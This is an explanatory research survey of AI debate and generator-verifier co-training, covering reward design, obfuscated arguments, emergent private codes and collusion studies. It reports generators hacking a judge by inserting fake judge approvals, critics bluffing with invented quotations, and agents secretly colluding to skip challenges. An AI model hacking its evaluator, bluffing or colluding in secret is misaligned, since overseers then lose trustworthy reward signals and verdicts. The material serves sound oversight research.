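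The usual defence is to freeze the judge and use a fixed program to convert its votes into rewards of r for one player and 1 − r for the other. Because the rewards always sum to 1, the players cannot increase their total by cooperating. Either player can still win by misleading the judge, which is the main difficulty in debate training.

### Opposed rewards can still produce wrong answers

Even if every premise holds, the argument only shows that the two players won't cooperate against the developer. They can compete as hard as possible and still leave the judge with a false belief.

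*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proves this in a simple model where debaters can reveal facts but can't lie. Suppose a claim is true only if 13 separate facts all hold, and they all do. The judge initially gives each fact a 50% chance of holding, and each debater may reveal ten facts. The honest debater reveals ten of the 13, which is the most it can do, and its opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. Three of the 13 remain unknown, so the judge gives the true claim a probability of only one in eight.

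Researchers who design debate protocols therefore treat truth as a separate requirement. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the game is zero-sum by definition, but a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that honesty be the best strategy for both sides, and that this remain true for debaters with realistic computing power.

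The second condition matters because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. A critic that fails to find such a flaw looks the same to a developer as one that is sparing the generator, so the developer can't infer cooperation from unchallenged errors alone. Changing the reward won't help if the critic can't find the flaw.

### What accuracy rewards leave open

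A verifier rewarded for matching true labels loses reward whenever it passes an error, so it has no reason to spare the generator. The same is true of false claims in a prover-verifier game. But the verifier's accuracy also rises when answers become easier to judge. The honest checker in the running example scores 90 and could score 100 if the generator submitted 100 blank pages.

The generator would normally gain nothing by cooperating with the verifier in this way. If its reward depends only on true labels, it can increase that reward only by giving more right answers, so any gain it shares with the verifier is harmless. The risk comes from anything else that affects the generator, such as a reward for the verifier's approval or weights shared with the verifier.

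*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in a system where the generator and verifier share weights. The model writes several solutions to a programming problem, then scores them two at a time. Its scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainly right. For each solution, the verifier's reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the test result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over the pair.

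If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the verifier earns most when they are obviously wrong. Singh and colleagues warn that this could lead to an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the generator gradually starts producing empty or trivially wrong programs because they are so easy to judge. They argue for this mainly by reasoning about the rewards. The generator earns reward only for correct programs, so the verifier's reward can affect it only through the shared weights. The loop seems most likely on problems where every attempt fails, because the generator's advantages are then all zero and its own reward provides no gradient against this change.

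To counter this, they train the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct solution, so two empty programs earn it nothing. An empty program next to a correct one is still easy to judge, but the generator's own reward favours the correct one. As a side effect, a verifier in doubt does better by being lenient, because giving every solution a 1 now earns at least 0.5 on every pair, while giving every solution a 0 earns at most 0.5.

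A second countermeasure deals with verifiers that rate everything 0.5. Such a verifier gets a reward of 0.5 on every solution. A verifier that estimates a solution is 70 percent likely to be right would get more on average, 0.7, by rating it 1. But one that is still close to guessing would gain little from more extreme ratings, so it may keep rating everything 0.5. Singh and colleagues give no reward for a rating more than 0.2 from the truth, so a rating of 0.5 gets zero. In a version of the system that rates solutions one at a time, training without this threshold made the generator's performance collapse.

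With both measures in place, a 4-billion-parameter model improved at solving problems and at verifying solutions. Ordinary training used all eight samples per problem for solutions, while co-training used four for solutions and four for verification. The co-trained model's first attempts were still better by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. When it chose the best of 16 solutions, it reached 53.9 percent on the older version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.4 percent for the model trained to rate solutions one at a time. These results show that the safeguards are compatible with good training, but not how much the pairing rule contributed or how often the loop would occur without it.

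Shared rewards allow more tacit cooperation than zero-sum rewards, as *Soft-SVeRL* showed when the verifier collapsed into always saying yes. A true label on the final answer removes the reward for undeserved approval, but the generator and verifier may still develop habits that nobody else can follow.

### Private codes under a common reward

In the 2010s, researchers studying emergent communication saw such habits form in small neural networks. They gave pairs of networks a common reward and a channel for sending symbols with no fixed meaning. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one network questioned another about an object that only the second could see. Most of the languages the pairs invented earned near-perfect rewards, but people couldn't interpret them. Stricter limits on how the networks could communicate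 made the languages more like human ones.

Starting from a human language didn't solve the problem. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) treated translation as a game between two models that passed messages in English. When the models were rewarded only for success at the task, their messages could drift far from normal English. The best results came from combining a constraint that favoured likely English sentences with one that tied the messages to pictures.

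Later work studied language models, which can hide a message in ordinary-looking text. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that trained pairs of senders and receivers to do this. A generator could in principle use such a code to mark answers for the verifier to accept. If the verifier's approval is the shared reward, both gain from the code. If the reward depends on true labels, the verifier gains only when the marks are accurate, so the code may be unreadable without being misleading. If the two have opposed rewards, the verifier loses when it accepts marked answers that are wrong.

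### Collusion among agents outside training

Two studies from 2026 examine whether language models collude when they have the chance. Neither trains the models or involves verifiers, so they provide only indirect evidence about co-training.

Nakamura and colleagues gave teams of agents shared tasks, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and gave two members of each team a private channel. The two weren't told to misuse it, but they gained an advantage over their teammates in 11 of the 19 models tested. That is weak evidence, because about half the models would show some advantage by chance if the channel made no difference. The messages looked clearly more collusive in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both counts rose to 15. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to coordinate in general, and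 the design can't fully separate that from the effect of secrecy.

Competitive games gave a stronger result. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret channel and described it as unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted almost every time. The other two refused, but often accepted when the description left out the unfairness. In a four-player bluffing game, small models used the channel to agree not to challenge each other. The colluding players' overall challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, and their scores roughly tripled.

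That agreement closely resembles a critic sparing a generator, but it benefited both parties because there were two other players who could lose. Two of four players can gain together even if all four rewards add up to a constant, so the no-joint-gain argument holds only for two-player games. If a developer adds a second critic and the rewards of all three models sum to a constant, the generator and one critic can gain at the other critic's expense.

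## Debate training: opposed rewards before a fallible judge

Opposed rewards remove the incentive for the generator and critic to go easy on each other, but training still needs a way to decide which of them is right. In RLAC, an outside validator could check the disputed claim against Wikipedia. Debate training targets questions where no such check is available, so a judge, usually a weaker model, reads both sides and picks a winner. The judge's mistakes therefore become part of the reward, and either player can learn to exploit them.

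### The original game

*AI safety via debate* proposed the game as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. One round goes like this:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
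4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an honest debater can beat a dishonest one, and training both agents to win should make both honest.

A counting problem shows how debate could help a judge settle a question too hard to answer alone. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose a debater claims there are 170, and the rules require separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to 170, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The debater must then split that half in the same way. After about ten splits, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and this one easy test, not a count of all the primes. A debater who claimed 168 could give true counts at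 every split, leaving the opponent no false count to attack.

Most questions don't divide this neatly. If an objection rests on a concept the judge doesn't understand, or contradicts something the judge firmly believes, the false answer can win. The paper argues that above some level of judging skill, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can settle. Whether a particular judge reaches that level has to be tested.

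Its one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search algorithm chose their moves, so no debater was trained. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when given the debaters' pixels. Its accuracy with the debaters' pixels fell to 74.4 percent if the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

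The lies that still worked mostly involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. This is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater couldn't show that a stroke was missing. Competition had removed only the mistakes that an opponent could refute under the rules.

### Debate against unopposed persuasion

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used training instead of search in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model defended different answers to a multiple-choice question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant", which has no opponent and argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

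As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and by the end of training, 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

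The researchers then tested the debaters and consultants with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained with. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked only on the judge they had trained with, a form of judge hacking, and an opponent's presence discouraged such tricks.

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. Refutation doesn't seem to have caused it, although the theory of debate relies on refutation. The judge was right 77 percent of the time with debate and 75 percent of the time when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, neither written in response to the other. Debates without replies also did as well as debates with them.

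Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment measures whether the judge picks the right side. It can't show whether a generator that chooses its own answer learns to choose better.

### A co-trained critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this. The generator and critic shared the weights of one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition. The judge solved about 66 percent of them on its own, and the generator started slightly below that.

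The judge read the question, solution and critique, but not the players' private reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was correct. The generator received its share of the votes, r, and the critic received 1 − r. One comparison run trained the generator on known answers instead.

| Reward for the generator | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
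| Judge's verdict after a co-trained critic's objection | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers. The two-point gain is small, and its certainty is hard to assess. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

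After accuracy peaked, the generator trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, which matters more to a developer without labels than the two extra points.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If the judge accepts A right answers and C wrong ones, and rejects B wrong answers and D right ones, then

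MCC = (A × B − C × D) / √((A + C)(A + D)(B + C)(B + D))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that accepts the same share of right and wrong answers has an MCC of 0. The honest checker in the running example scores 0.79. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

The unopposed generator hacked the judge by inserting remarks into its solutions, written as if by the judge or by a critic who had found no flaws. About 90 percent of solutions contained such remarks 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and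 answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may be finished already or may arrive later. The solution then included an imaginary judge's approval of the logic and the words "Easy win". The real judge repeated the flawed argument and accepted it. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's weights never changed, so the generator's text must have caused this.

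With a critic in the game, the generator still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same hacks. In one solution to a minimisation problem, it assumed that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that at this bound an equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The generator's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge who checked only whether the answer looked plausible would probably have missed the error. This judge followed up the objection and ruled against the generator.

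Some of the stability may come from debate's lower learning rate and split batches, which slowed the generator's training, so hacking might have needed more time to appear. The higher peak is better evidence that the critic helped, because a slower run along the same path would reach the same peak. Cross-play suggests that learning did level off. Against a fixed critic, the generator improved until about 40 percent of the way through the run, while the critic stopped improving at about 25 percent.

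Making the judge's task easier in other ways didn't work as well. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the generator hacked the judge faster than in the ordinary baseline. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The tests with misaligned prompts had similar results. The generator recovered with or without a critic, but the judge stayed reliable for longer with one. With no critic and a weakened judge, the generator spent about 20 percent of the run learning to ignore the instruction and then started hacking.

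Kenton and colleagues' results show that an opposed critic can be better than none, but they don't compare opposed rewards with shared ones, because the baseline has no critic. If the developer gave both players the reward r, the critic would get the most reward by persuading the judge to accept every solution, right or wrong. That would probably speed up the hacking, but Kenton and colleagues didn't train such a critic.

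### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured the longer argument. This also harms the generator's training, because the generator can't learn from its rewards if it loses whatever it writes.

Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training with current models. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. However, if an error takes 300 words to explain, a critic under these limits can't explain it properly, and the judge may accept a wrong answer. *AI safety via debate* also recommended short statements, but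 to make it harder for a debater to manipulate a human judge.

The reward scheme encourages bluffing. In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie, but a critic that earns 1 − r gains nothing by agreeing. When the generator is right, the critic can earn reward only by making the judge doubt a correct answer, and training reinforces whichever critique does that best. Once the generator gets 75 percent of problems right, the critic spends three quarters of its practice attacking correct answers. The critic in these runs learned to attack small ambiguities in the wording of problems, though this rarely won it a majority of the votes.

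Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the critic did win this way. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution so harshly that the judge rejected more and more right answers. It may seem odd that a generator can improve while its right answers keep losing. But its training depends on how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one, and that difference can survive even when the verdicts get worse. Here is an invented case with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

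| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Extra reward for being right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 82% |
| Late in training | 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 58% |

The judge's verdicts are now little better than a coin toss, but the generator still gets as much extra reward for being right as it did before. The MCC falls only from 0.42 to 0.32, so hacking will look much worse in a study that counts correct verdicts than in one that uses the MCC. But if the critic keeps improving until the judge rejects everything, the extra reward for being right falls to zero. And the judge is already a bad one for anyone who wants to use its verdicts rather than just the trained generator.

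The concurrent experiment used easier problems, most of which its model could solve from the start. Its critic therefore practiced almost entirely on attacking right answers, which may be one reason bluffing took over. Kenton and colleagues also point to the easier problems. They think the lack of room for improvement led the other team to weaken the model by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. Having the last word doesn't explain the difference by itself, because Kenton and colleagues' critic had it too.

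A weaker judge makes bluffing easier. In one test, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem alone. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question. Even so, the judge stayed reliable for longer with this critic than with none. Letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to the level of debate before the normal judge, although the replies fell short of honest argument and used capital letters and accusations. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

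The researchers also tested whether the critic was unable to make better objections or had no incentive to make them. They froze the generator and trained the critic with known answers in two ways. One critic gave its own verdict on each solution, was rewarded for accuracy, and learned to classify solutions reasonably well. The other was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the true verdict, so it had to support right answers and oppose wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly. The model could evidently learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it struggled to persuade the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge rarely changed its verdict. Either problem would limit what any critic can achieve, however it is rewarded.

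### Does the critic have to be trained?

In the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, reached a different result in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-N selection, in which a model draws several candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. The procedure had four steps:

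1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read every solution with each of its critiques and gave a probability that the solution was correct.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that lowered this probability most. They then averaged the judge's scores for each solution using these weights.
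4. To imitate a trained generator, they gave more weight to the solutions with the highest averages, and measured how many of the favoured solutions were really correct.

The number of draws sets the strength of the selection. If 50 candidates are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-10 selection keeps the candidate at rank k is

(k/50)¹⁰ − ((k − 1)/50)¹⁰

The best candidate therefore gets 18 percent of the weight, and the best five together get 65 percent. With one draw, every candidate gets equal weight, which represents an untrained player.

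The study covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (formal proofs) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). On the programming questions, selecting solutions against the judge alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an untrained critic corrected this. Also selecting the harshest critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three sets. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains on programming and puzzles, because a generator given only more room to think did worse there than one facing a critic.

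Arcadia Alignment calls the result on training the critic inconclusive. Stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates too noisy to detect small gains. The effect also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Selecting harsher critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the strongest critiques included an input on which the program fails. It hurt on at least one, where even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input.

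One of the successful critiques shows that a judge can reach the right verdict after hearing a faulty argument. The program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every node of a network. For a line of three nodes, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The critic said that the right value was 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The right value is 5, so the critic was correct that the program was wrong but gave false evidence for it.

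The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their apparent conflict:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How the players improve | A long run of weight updates | Selection from 50 samples per question |
| Critiques behind each solution's reward | 1 | Average over 50 |
| Untrained critic | No better than none | Raises accuracy in general |
| Optimised critic | Raises peak accuracy and keeps the judge reliable | No detectable further gain |

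Optimisation pressure is probably the most important difference. Selection can only favour solutions that the model already writes fairly often, and it starts afresh with each question. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick universal if it works on many questions, as happened with the imaginary judges. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks spread easily. When they cut the training set to a fifth, a generator trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while a generator rewarded by the judge showed a smaller gap. They infer that skill at convincing a judge generalises more easily than skill at mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same blind spots on every problem. A frozen critic may work on 50 samples from an unchanged generator but fail once the generator has learned which objections the critic makes.

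The number of critiques matters too. In the study by Arcadia Alignment, even the "untrained critic" is an average over 50 critiques, which reduces the effect of bad objections. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging over more critiques improved accuracy a lot, while choosing the harshest ones did little, except on programming questions where the generator could reply. During training, Kenton and colleagues sampled only one critique for each solution they scored, so a mediocre critic would have produced a much noisier reward. The two results are therefore compatible. An untrained critic may be enough under light optimization pressure and with many samples, while a long training run may need a critic that keeps learning. But the evidence for the need for continued learning is thin, because it comes from a brief report of preliminary runs.

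### When a critic helps the judge

A critic's starting ability may matter as much as its training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured this without training any model. Their critic reads a solution and agrees or disagrees with it. The game is not zero-sum, because both players can win if the solution is right and the critic agrees. The comparison is again consultancy, but here the generator argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one.

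The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Samples of the judge's correct verdicts were also reviewed to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
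|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objection as a claim to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, these five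 pairings can't show which matters more.

In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that wasn't enough. When Elasky and colleagues tested adding a second consultant on the code tasks, it didn't match the benefit of adding a critic. Further rounds of argument added little, as nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement.

This offers another possible reason why the frozen critics of Kenton and colleagues failed. Their model started at about the judge's level on the task, so a frozen critic would have given the judge little new information, and only training could give it an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, was stronger than its judges from the start. Training generators against frozen critics of different strengths would test this explanation.

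Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on labelled examples before using a critic to produce rewards. Their critics were not rewarded for misleading the judge. With opposed rewards, one measurement at the start of training would not be enough, because a critic that earns 1 − r can become both better at recognising errors and more likely to invent them.
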